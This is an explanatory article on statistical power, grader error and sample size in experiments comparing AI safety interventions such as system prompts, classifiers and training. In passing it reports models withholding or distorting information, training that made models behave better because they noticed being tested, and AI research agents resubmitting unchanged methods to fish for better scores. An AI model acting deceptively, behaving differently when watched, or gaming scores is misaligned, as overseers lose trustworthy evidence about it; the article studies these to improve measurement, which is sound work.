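# Statistical power and measurement reliability in comparing AI safety interventions

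## What is compared when two safety interventions are tested?

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to the way a company deploys it, meant to make its behaviour safer. Developers may retrain the model, add a filter, or rewrite its standing instructions. They then run an experiment to test whether harmful or dishonest responses have become rarer. How far anyone can trust the result depends partly on the experiment's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It also depends on the reliability of the measurements, which is roughly how consistent the scores are. AI safety researchers have only fairly recently begun to apply these ideas, which are long established in other sciences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that tests of language models are experiments, and that the people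 publishing them had largely ignored what other fields know about planning and analysing experiments.

### From prompts to a difference

Researchers choose prompts that might provoke the behaviour they worry about, such as requests for dangerous instructions or a user's mistaken belief that a flattering model might endorse. They send each prompt to the model under two conditions, or arms, one with the intervention and one without it. (Some studies compare two interventions in the same way.) A grader then scores every response, most simply as 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. The average score in each arm is its failure rate, and the researchers subtract one arm's rate from the other's. When the prompts are attacks, worded to get round a model's refusals, papers call the failure rate the attack success rate.

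Graders vary widely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list a human reader, a search for certain strings of text, and a second language model that judges the first. A grader can also be a classifier trained for the purpose. *SEDATE* (2026), which lowers harmful output by intervening on a set of a model's neurons, used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and recorded a drop of 40 percentage points in unsafe English responses from one model. Some graders score a whole conversation or the full record of an agent's actions.

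The interventions are just as varied. One of the easiest to apply is a system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, gave eight models a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first, then had a language model grade ten-turn conversations for sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user against the evidence. Failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another intervention is to filter a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% once a classifier screened incoming prompts, and 0.5% when another also screened responses. Developers can also train the model further. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI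 taught its o3 model to reason about a written rule against deception, after which covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases.

Differences of that size can survive a good deal of careless measurement. Smaller ones may not, and a made-up case shows why.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the prompts of some kind without an intervention and on 5% with it. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of the real failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable responses (its false positive rate), in both arms alike. Over 1,000 responses per arm, the expected counts are these:

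| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 50 |
| Real failures that the grader flags | 90 | 45 |
| Acceptable responses | 900 | 950 |
| Acceptable responses that the grader flags | 90 | 95 |
| All flagged responses | 180 | 140 |
| Recorded failure rate | 18% | 14% |

The intervention halves the failures, but the recorded failure rate falls by only about a fifth, even though the experiment was run correctly. The grader is right nine times in ten and treats both arms the same, but acceptable responses are so much more common than failures that the ones it wrongly marks as failures substantially raise the recorded rate in both arms.

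A grader this fallible is plausible. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check short science answers against lists of required points. The model credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. These figures don't directly measure errors in safety grading, which may be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

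### Scores and their errors

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded score and the thing it should capture. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply to automated graders a distinction that social scientists have long drawn. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree with one another. Systematic error pushes them in a consistent direction, so repeating the measurement does not remove it. The classical theory of testing starts from a short equation:

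observed score = true score + error

A response's "true score" is the average score it would get if the same procedure graded it over and over. The name is slightly unfortunate, because this average is not necessarily the correct answer. Suppose the grader in the example makes its mistakes independently each time. A real failure then has a true score of 0.9. Each time it is graded, the observed score is either 1, with an error of +0.1, or 0, with an error of −0.9. The first happens nine times as often as the second, so these random errors average out to zero.

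The remaining, systematic part of the error is the gap between a response's true score and its reference label, the label that researchers treat as correct when they check a grader. A careful human reader would label the failure 1, but its true score is 0.9. An acceptable response should be labeled 0, but its true score is 0.1. Averaged over all responses, these gaps raise the recorded failure rate from 10% to 18% without the intervention (8 points) and from 5% to 14% with it (9 points). The increase is larger with the intervention because that arm contains more acceptable responses to flag by mistake, so a true difference of 5 points is recorded as 4 points.

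Miller uses the same equation to split a score into an average and a random part, but there the randomness comes from the model, which may answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next. Safety comparisons usually contain both kinds of error, and a single score of 0 or 1 is not enough to tell which kind produced it.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. In the arm without the intervention it is 0.39, since the observed scores have a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148 and the true scores, which are either 0.9 or 0.1, have a variance of 0.058. In the arm with the intervention it drops to 0.25, although the grader is just as accurate. Failures are rarer in that arm, so the true scores vary less and noise makes up more of the observed variance. Zhu likewise points out that published reliability figures depend on how varied the graded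 responses are as well as on the grader.

Validity is the degree to which scores capture the property they are meant to capture. In the example, 90 of the 180 responses flagged without the intervention are real failures, so half the flags are wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes reliability from validity using a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A grader that mistakes every polite refusal for compliance would also be reliable but not valid.

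### From scores to a statistical test

Researchers rarely care about one particular list of prompts, so Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated studies, each with a new draw of prompts. With 1,000 separate prompts in each arm, the standard errors are about 1.2 points for the recorded rate of 18%, 1.1 for the rate of 14%, and 1.6 for the difference between them. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so for the recorded difference of 4 points it would run from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

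The effect size is how big the difference is. In the example, the true difference is 5 points, a fall of a half, and the recorded difference is 4 points, a fall of about a fifth. The p-value is the probability of recording a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had in fact changed nothing. For the 4-point difference, it is about 0.015. Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. At that level, about 5 in every 100 tests of interventions that change nothing will still produce a significant result.

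Power is the probability that a study will reach significance if the intervention works. In the example, significance requires a measured difference of at least 3.2 points. Studies will measure a difference of 4 points on average, but with a standard error of 1.6, many will measure less than 3.2. The power is about 69%, and it would be higher if grading were perfect.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 responses under an orchestration policy and in 1 of 72 from the plain models. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7 and a p-value of 0.116. With a sample this small, the data are compatible with a policy that slightly reduces failures, makes no difference, or adds failures in more than one response out of seven. *PresenceBench* rightly reports the result as a hypothesis for others to test, since it doesn't prove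 that the policy is harmful or that it is harmless.

### Three claims that one subtraction might support

The narrowest claim is that the grader flagged 180 of these responses in one arm and 140 in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive statement, and nobody can dispute it once the flagged responses are counted. It is of little use to a developer, because nobody will deploy the model on only those prompts.

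A second claim is that this model behaves differently on prompts of this kind. This is an inference from a sample to a population, so it requires a standard error. It also requires a grader whose mistakes do not account for the difference, and prompts that resemble the situations that matter. OpenAI found that its training against deception also made models more aware of being tested, and that this awareness by itself reduced covert behaviour. On a separate set of conversations representative of ordinary use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller proportional drop than in the staged tests. OpenAI warns that it measured the two differently, so the difference between the two drops is only suggestive.

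The broadest claim is that the method works in general, on other models and in other settings. A single comparison is weak evidence for this claim, however many prompts it contains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied a filter that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action and blocks the action if they look unsafe. On digital office tasks, the filter raised the safety score of all four models tested, in one case from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that ended in a confirmed safe success rose for one model and fell for the other three. Running more office tasks would not have revealed this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods, then tested the best ones on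 a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training methods are also harder to compare because each training run produces a slightly different model.

Even a general effect may not be an improvement in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reserve the term "evaluative" for claims that safety has improved, which depend on whether the quantity being compared is a sensible proxy for safety. For example, the accuracy prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made every model more likely to ignore or dismiss what users had said about their feelings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate of these dismissive responses rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Someone who measured only sycophancy would have recorded a large and highly significant improvement.

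### Two ways to be wrong

A comparison can miss a real effect. In the running example, the intervention prevents half of all failures, yet 31 studies in 100 would find no significant difference. Researchers who conclude from this that it does not work would reject a useful intervention because their experiment was too small or their grader too noisy. Ordinary variation between runs can also hide an effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their tests, sycophancy rates changed by 3 to 5 points. That is small compared with reductions of 24 points or more, but about as large as the whole effect in the example.

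The opposite mistake is to accept an effect that is trivial or false. Some false results occur by chance, and repeated attempts make them more likely. Chen and colleagues found some of their automated researchers resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, and they note that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards even when nobody cheats. Very large samples can make trivial effects statistically significant. With 100,000 prompts per arm, a fall in the true failure rate from 10% to 9.5% would give a p-value of about 0.0002, but many developers would not think half a percentage point enough to justify the intervention. A false result can also come from the grader, if it errs more often on one arm's responses than on the other's. Adding prompts does not correct that error, and it makes the spurious difference look more certain.

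## How much statistical power does grader error cost?

A grader that makes the same mistakes equally often in both arms will not create a difference where there is none, but it can easily hide one. How much it hides depends on its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR). Suppose the model really fails on a share p of the prompts. The grader flags a fraction TPR of those failures. It also flags a fraction FPR of the acceptable responses, which make up the other 1 − p. Adding the two gives

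recorded rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook with the thermometer, uses this formula for attack success rates. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, go a step further and work out what happens to a difference between two rates. The false positive rate appears in both, so most of it cancels, leaving

recorded difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

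Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. In the running example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a true difference of 5 points shows up as 4. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flips a coin, and grading more prompts will not make a coin-flipping grader useful. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit, therefore assumes that TPR is higher than FPR.

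The relative reduction in the example shrank further, from a half to about a fifth, entirely because of false positives. A grader that only missed failures would lower both recorded rates by the same factor, so the recorded reduction would still be a half. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, from medical research, uses the same true rates of 10% and 5%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the true ratio of 2 becomes 1.46.

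When an intervention has no effect, grader errors that are equally common in both groups leave the false alarm rate at the usual 5%. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the same point about studies that misjudge who was exposed to a hazard, which in simple cases lose power without producing more false alarms.

Shrinking a measured difference can also make a harmful change look acceptable. Suppose a developer will accept a cheaper filter if it adds no more than 2 points to the failure rate. A filter that really adds 2.4 points will appear to add 1.9, and it will pass a large enough test. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* describes the same danger in trials that try to show a new vaccine is no worse than an old one.

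### The cost in responses

A study has 80% power when the difference it can expect to record is 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these reach the significance threshold, and the other 0.84 put four studies in five beyond it. If r₁ and r₂ are the recorded rates, and every response answers a separate prompt, this means

responses per arm = 2.8² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The formula gives about 430 responses per arm with a perfect grader, which records rates of 10% and 5%, and about 1,300 with the imperfect grader, which records rates of 18% and 14%.

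The threefold increase is the product of two factors. The shrunken difference contributes 1.56 (1/0.8²), and extra noise contributes 1.95. The noise grows because a yes-or-no score varies most when both outcomes are equally common, and the grader's false positives push both rates towards 50%.

A team that assumed perfect grading and collected 430 responses per arm would have 36% power instead of 80%. In the earlier example, with 1,000 responses per arm, power was 69%, but would have been 99% with a perfect grader.

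Researchers who know the two error rates can undo the shrinkage by dividing the recorded difference by J, which turns 4 points back into 5. But they have to divide the standard error by J too, which raises it from 1.6 points to 2, so the p-value doesn't change. The correction makes the estimate right on average but doesn't recover the lost power.

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of human-labelled responses and account for the uncertainty in their test. Suppose a developer wants to certify that a model fails less than 10% of the time, using 10,000 graded responses and the running example's grader. By their formula, a model with a true failure rate of about 9.2% would have an even chance of passing if the developer knew the error rates exactly. If the developer estimated them from 100 labelled responses, 10 of them failures,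 the model's true rate would have to be about 3.8% for the same chance. Nearly nine-tenths of the added uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate. The developer would do better to ignore the grader and use the 100 human labels alone. A test for any difference between two arms doesn't lose power this way, because it works without estimates of the error rates as long as they are the same in both arms.

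Medical researchers have checked calculations of this kind by simulation. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* concerns a trial of 2,512 people whose outcomes came from a program that read medical records. If the program had made no errors, the trial would have had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 points. As the program's accuracy fell, the smallest difference the trial could detect with that power grew more than proportionally, but it stayed under 10 points even when the program classified only 80% of each kind of record correctly. The simulated power closely matched the calculated power.

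### Why false positives dominate when failures are rare

Many of the failures developers care about most occur in fewer than 1% of responses. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate from 0.9% to 0.4%. Detecting this difference would take about 4,050 responses per arm with a perfect grader. It would take about 20,300 with a grader that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, which most people would consider good.

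Almost all of that increase comes from the grader wrongly flagging 2% of acceptable responses. With that error alone, the comparison would need about 16,800 responses per arm. If the grader instead missed one failure in ten but raised no false alarms, the comparison would need about 4,500.

False alarms make the drop in failures hard to detect. In 1,000 responses without the intervention, there are 9 failures, and the grader flags about 8 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 991 acceptable responses. With the intervention, it flags 3 or 4 real failures and again about 20 acceptable responses. The total drops by 4 or 5 flags, but the number of false alarms in each arm varies by about that much from one sample to the next. As a rule of thumb, a false positive rate equal to the failure rate doubles the number of responses needed. With the running example's grader, which has a false positive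 rate of 10%, the experiment would need about 92,000 responses per arm.

Making a grader stricter about what it flags can therefore reduce the number of responses needed, even if it then misses more failures. A grader that caught only 60% of these rare failures but wrongly flagged just 0.2% of acceptable responses would need about 10,300 responses per arm, half as many as the "good" grader. However, the failures it misses may be the subtle ones, which the intervention may not reduce at all.

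This also complicates the usual advice on choosing a grader. Collot and colleagues recommend the one with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the grader's success rates on failures and on acceptable responses. They simulated 100,000 choices among three graders for ranking models with failure rates between 1% and 50%. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best grader 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better general criterion, but J measures only how much grader error shrinks the difference between failure rates, not the noise. Collot and colleagues describe two real graders of safety violations, one with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.15, the other with 0.57 and 0.08, and prefer the first because its J is higher. To compare failure rates of 10% and 5%, the two graders need nearly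 the same number of responses per arm, about 2,650 for the first and 2,690 for the second. To compare rates of 0.9% and 0.4%, the first needs about 220,000 per arm and the second about 200,000.

### Scores on a scale

Some graders rate how harmful a response is, say from 0 to 10. If their errors are purely random, averaging zero whatever the true score, the expected difference between the arms does not change. But the errors spread the scores out, which shrinks the standardised effect (the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores).

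Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the intervention lowers the average by 0.4. The standardised effect is 0.2, and an experiment with 80% power needs about 390 responses per arm. If grading adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the variances add, so the observed scores have a variance of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The average still falls by 0.4, but the standardised effect is only 0.16. Reliability is 4 ÷ 6.25 = 0.64, and its square root, 0.8, is the factor by which the effect has shrunk. The required number of responses is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.64, to about 610 per arm.

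Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish clearly between raw and standardised effects. Replication Index's *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) criticises an article by Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman, discussed below, for this. With pass-or-fail grades, grader error shrinks even the raw difference. If a failure is scored 1 and an acceptable response 0, errors can only lower the score of a failure and raise the score of an acceptable response. The same problem occurs, less severely, when scores bunch at one end of a ten-point scale.

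The 1 ÷ reliability rule still works for pass-or-fail grades. In the running example, the reliability was 0.39 in one arm and 0.25 in the other. Pooling the variances gives 0.33, and dividing 1 by that gives the threefold increase found above. This calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent each time it grades a response. If a grader always repeats its own verdict, grading the responses twice will make it look perfectly reliable. But if it makes just as many mistakes, the experiment still needs 1,300 responses per arm, because the required sample size depends on how well the scores track the reference labels.

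All these figures assume that the arms use separate prompts, that grading errors are independent across responses, and that there are enough flagged responses for a normal approximation. Sending the same prompts to both arms usually lowers the figures. They also assume that the grader's error rates are the same in both arms, which Collot and colleagues and Stanford AIMS Lab both state as a condition. This assumption is the most likely to fail, since an intervention that changes how a model writes could easily change the error rates in one arm.

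### How often safety graders err

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four graders against the majority vote of three people on 596 responses to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for this task, had a recall (true positive rate) of 0.974 and a precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) of 0.835. The other three graders were general chat models with a short grading prompt. Their precision was between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the worst missed 94% of the harmful responses.

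Gao's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Veyon Solutions, and uses one dataset. The chat models were small open ones from 2024, and Gao did not tune the prompts, so the low recall may not generalize to the larger models that many laboratories now use as graders.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four trained classifiers on 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful. The table gives both sets of error rates and the number of responses per arm that a comparison of interventions would need with each grader if the same rates held. For Gao's graders, the FPR is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

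| Grader | Source | TPR | FPR | Responses per arm, 10% v. 5% | Responses per arm, 0.9% v. 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | – | 1 | 0 | 430 | 4,050 |
| WildGuard | Eiras and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1,300 | 93,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Eiras and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1,300 | 98,000 |
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 0.97 | 0.16 | 1,600 | 130,000 |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.22 | 2,800 | 250,000 |
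| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | Gao | 0.65 | 0.13 | 3,200 | 260,000 |
| ShieldGemma | Eiras and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4,400 | 360,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Gao | 0.17 | 0.01 | 4,900 | 230,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | Gao | 0.06 | 0.01 | 22,000 | 1,400,000 |

The running example's grader would be near the top of this table. The figures in the last column are probably worse than they would be in ordinary use, because both datasets consist of responses to harmful requests. Many of the acceptable responses are near misses, whereas most of what a model writes in everyday conversation is plainly harmless and easier to grade. A team studying rare failures has to measure the false positive rate on its own material, which takes a lot of labelling, because a grader that raises no false alarms on 50 acceptable responses could still have a rate of 6%.

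Some false positives come from crude rules. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents about the danger. A grader that looks for stock refusal phrases found none and recorded a successful attack. Language-model graders make similar mistakes. One counted a response as compliance when the model had been asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices but explained how to investigate a hacked wallet. When Davis and colleagues kept the grading prompt fixed and changed only the grading model, the recorded success rate for one attack method ranged from 6% to 88%. They propose a grader that first infers the request from the response alone, then checks whether it matches the real request. The grader is designed to produce fewer false positives,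 even though it misses more successful attacks.

Gao suggests correcting a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. This works only if failures are as common in the experiment as they were in the data used to check the grader. About 45% of the responses in Gao's data were harmful. If only 10% were, the same classifier's precision would drop from 0.835 to about 0.40, and at 5% it would be about 0.24. Multiplying both arms by the same number also leaves the relative reduction unchanged. In the running example, it would still be about a fifth, when the true reduction is a half. Subtracting the FPR from each recorded rate and dividing the result by J gives the right answer in both arms.

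### Does a significant result count for more if the measurement was noisy?

A noisy study can reach statistical significance only with a large estimate. When the true effect is small, the studies that reach significance are mostly those in which chance exaggerated it. Loken and Gelman's 2017 article in *Science* warned against assuming that what "does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger", meaning that an effect detected despite a lot of noise must be especially strong. Gelman discussed the article in Retraction Watch's *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”* (2017).

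Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate the exaggeration. One assumes a true effect and a standard error, then asks what the significant estimates would look like if the study were repeated many times. Applied to the running example, where the true difference is 5 points, their formulas give these results:

| Responses per arm | Grader | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
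|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perfect | 27% | 9.5 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | Imperfect | 12% | 12.7 points | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | Perfect | 99% | 5.0 points | Almost none |
| 1,000 | Imperfect | 69% | 4.8 points | Almost none |

With 100 responses per arm and the imperfect grader, a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant. The grader shrinks the expected difference from 5 points to 4, but the significant estimates average 12.7 points, compared with 9.5 for a perfect grader. With 1,000 responses per arm, the imperfect grader's significant estimates are instead slightly too small. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

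A thousand responses per arm can still be too few. For the rare failure, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a study of this size has a power of about 10%. Its significant estimates average 1.7 points, and about 1 in 20 has the wrong sign. The smallest difference that could reach significance is 1.4 points. Without the intervention, the model fails only 0.9% of the time, so any significant estimate in the intervention's favour would exceed the largest possible reduction.

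Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) argues that Loken and Gelman's simulation confuses measurement error with sampling error, and that random measurement error alone shrinks estimates. Gelman raised the possibility of a mistake on his own blog, according to Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023). The table suggests that the two sides are describing different sets of studies. The imperfect grader shrinks the average estimate over all studies but enlarges it among small studies that reached significance, and neither effect makes a significant result from a noisy study better evidence.

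A more practical objection to Gelman and Carlin's method is that it needs a guess at the true effect that comes from outside the study. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on Daniël Lakens's blog, also points out that Gelman has since said he would not use these calculations in practice and values them mainly for making a point.

Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% (p = 0.015). Other research on the sex ratio suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. The 4-point difference in the running example, with 1,000 responses per arm, has the same p-value, but significant estimates there exceed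 the expected 4 points by only about a fifth on average, and almost none have the wrong sign.

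## How many prompts and responses does a comparison need?

The sample sizes above assume that each arm has its own prompts and that the model answers each prompt once. But researchers usually give both arms the same prompts, may collect several responses to each, and often write groups of similar prompts. Each of these choices changes how many prompts a comparison needs, sometimes severalfold.

For arms with separate prompts, the earlier formula can be written so that it covers any kind of score:

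prompts per arm = 2.8² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the true difference the researchers want to detect, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the scores in the two arms. For pass-or-fail scores, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. In the running example, with a perfect grader, the variances are 0.09 and 0.0475, which gives the 430 prompts per arm found earlier. Aiming for 90% power instead of 80% would change the 2.8 to 3.24 and raise the number of prompts by a third.

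Often the number of prompts is fixed, and the researchers want to know what they can hope to see. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the stated power:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ prompts per arm]

For a model that fails 10% of the time without the intervention, the smallest reduction a test can reliably detect is about 3.4 percentage points with 1,000 prompts per arm and 8.9 points with 100. With 100 prompts per arm, the intervention would therefore have to remove about nine-tenths of the failures for the test to reliably detect its effect.

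### Giving both arms the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely than others to make a model fail, whether or not the intervention is in place. If the arms have separate prompts, one arm may by chance get more of these prompts. Researchers can remove this source of noise by giving both arms the same prompts and analysing the difference between each prompt's scores in the two arms.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If r is the correlation between the arms, the covariance is rσ₁σ₂, so

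variance of a difference score = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

When both arms have the same variance σ², the variance of the paired differences is 2σ²(1 − r). The formula for the number of prompts is the same as before, with this variance in place of σ₁² + σ₂². Pairing doesn't change the number of prompts needed in each arm when r = 0, and halves it when r = 0.5. A high r also tends to make the difference scores less reliable, but this doesn't necessarily hurt the test.

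Suppose that in the running example 7% of prompts produce a failure only without the intervention, 2% only with it, and 3% in both arms. The failure rates are still 10% and 5%. The difference score is 1 for the 7%, −1 for the 2%, and 0 for everything else, so its variance is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875, which corresponds to an r of about 0.38. With a perfect grader, the comparison needs about 275 prompts and 550 responses. Independent arms would need a total of about 860 prompts and 860 responses.

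A poor grader reduces much of the advantage of pairing. In the running example, the imperfect grader lowers r to about 0.12 if it makes its mistakes independently in each arm. Pairing then reduces the requirement only from 1,300 prompts per arm to about 1,160.

The paired calculation is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and an r of 0.30, which requires 1,028 questions. Several standard power calculators return a number per arm based on the variance of one arm. Multiplying that number by 1 − r gives 515, because it omits the 2 in 2σ²(1 − r). Kotawala doesn't claim to know how often researchers make this mistake in published work.

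On real data, pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions a comparison needs. Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that a paired design typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one (the median ratio of unpaired to paired was 2.15). Results from the same model with and without a new system prompt might be even more closely correlated than results from different models, although an intervention that changes behaviour a great deal will lower the correlation.

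### Counting the prompts that disagree

McNemar's test (1947) compares paired results by counting only the discordant prompts, those that failed in one arm but not the other. If the intervention has no overall effect, a discordant prompt is equally likely to have failed in either arm.

A typical study of 275 prompts in the running example might find 19 that failed only without the intervention and 6 that failed only with it. The test statistic is the difference between these two counts divided by the square root of their sum, (19 − 6) ÷ √25 = 2.6, which gives a p-value of 0.009. The other 250 prompts don't affect the result. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead gives a p-value of 0.015.

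*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant prompts. The exact version is safer but has somewhat less power. When Kotawala simulated studies of 500 prompts designed to have 80% power, the exact test achieved a median of 76%, so a team planning to use it should collect somewhat more than 275 prompts. The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six discordant prompts, because even five that all favour the intervention give a p-value of 0.06. With six, the p-value is 0.03.

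A prompt can also be discordant by chance. If a model refuses a request half the time, it may well comply in one arm and refuse in the other even when the intervention doesn't change that rate.

### Another response or another prompt?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often repeated answers to the same harmful request receive different verdicts. Four small open models answered each of 876 requests five times at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and a language model graded the responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one verdict over the five attempts, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of requests still did. The grader's own inconsistency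 caused some of these changes.

A paired comparison therefore contains two kinds of noise, apart from any grader error. Prompt noise arises because the intervention changes the chance of failure more on some prompts than on others, so the average change depends on which prompts the researchers happened to choose. Response noise arises because the model might have answered the same prompt differently. Averaging K responses per prompt in each arm divides the response noise by K but leaves the prompt noise alone. In Miller's formula, the two variances appear as separate terms:

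prompts = 2.8² × (prompt variance + response variance ÷ K) ÷ δ²

The response variance here is the sum over both arms. Miller illustrates the formula with a test that has no response noise, where each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a prompt variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to about 730. That number applies only under those assumptions, so a team planning a safety comparison needs variances from its own earlier results.

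Miller offered no evidence on how large the two kinds of noise are in practice. Wang (2025) measured both in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang collected scores on individual questions from many tests and compared every pair of models on the questions they shared, more than 100,000 pairs. Where models had answered each question repeatedly, Wang used the variation among those answers to measure the response noise. An average over a few answers still contains some response noise, so Wang subtracted that contribution from the variance of the average differences between models to get the prompt noise.

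Noise from the models' varying answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from problem choice was usually less than half of that from varying answers. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that from varying answers. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error in that comparison to roughly a quarter of its original size. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

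The likely reason is that language models are similar and do badly on the same questions. Pairing therefore removes most of the prompt noise, but it cannot reduce response noise, which is independent in each arm. Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one response per prompt, the variance of the difference score is about p(1 − p). For a failure rate of 10% that is 0.09, close to the 0.0875 in the running example.

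Wang's data all come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and safety tests may differ. In Larsen's study, 72% to 82% of requests received the same verdict in all 20 attempts. The model's chance of failing on these requests is probably close to 0 or 1, which leaves little response noise to average away. The other requests were concentrated in certain subjects, especially requests for copyrighted text. An intervention that fixes one type of failure but not another also creates prompt noise, which repeated responses to the same prompts can't reduce.

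To see what repetition buys, suppose that the variance of 0.0875 in the running example consists of 0.0275 from prompts and 0.06 from responses, a ratio of about one to two. With a perfect grader, the design would need:

| Responses per prompt in each arm | Prompts | Total responses in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 275 |
| 2 | 180 | 360 |
| 3 | 150 | 450 |
| 5 | 125 | 625 |
| 10 | 105 | 1,050 |

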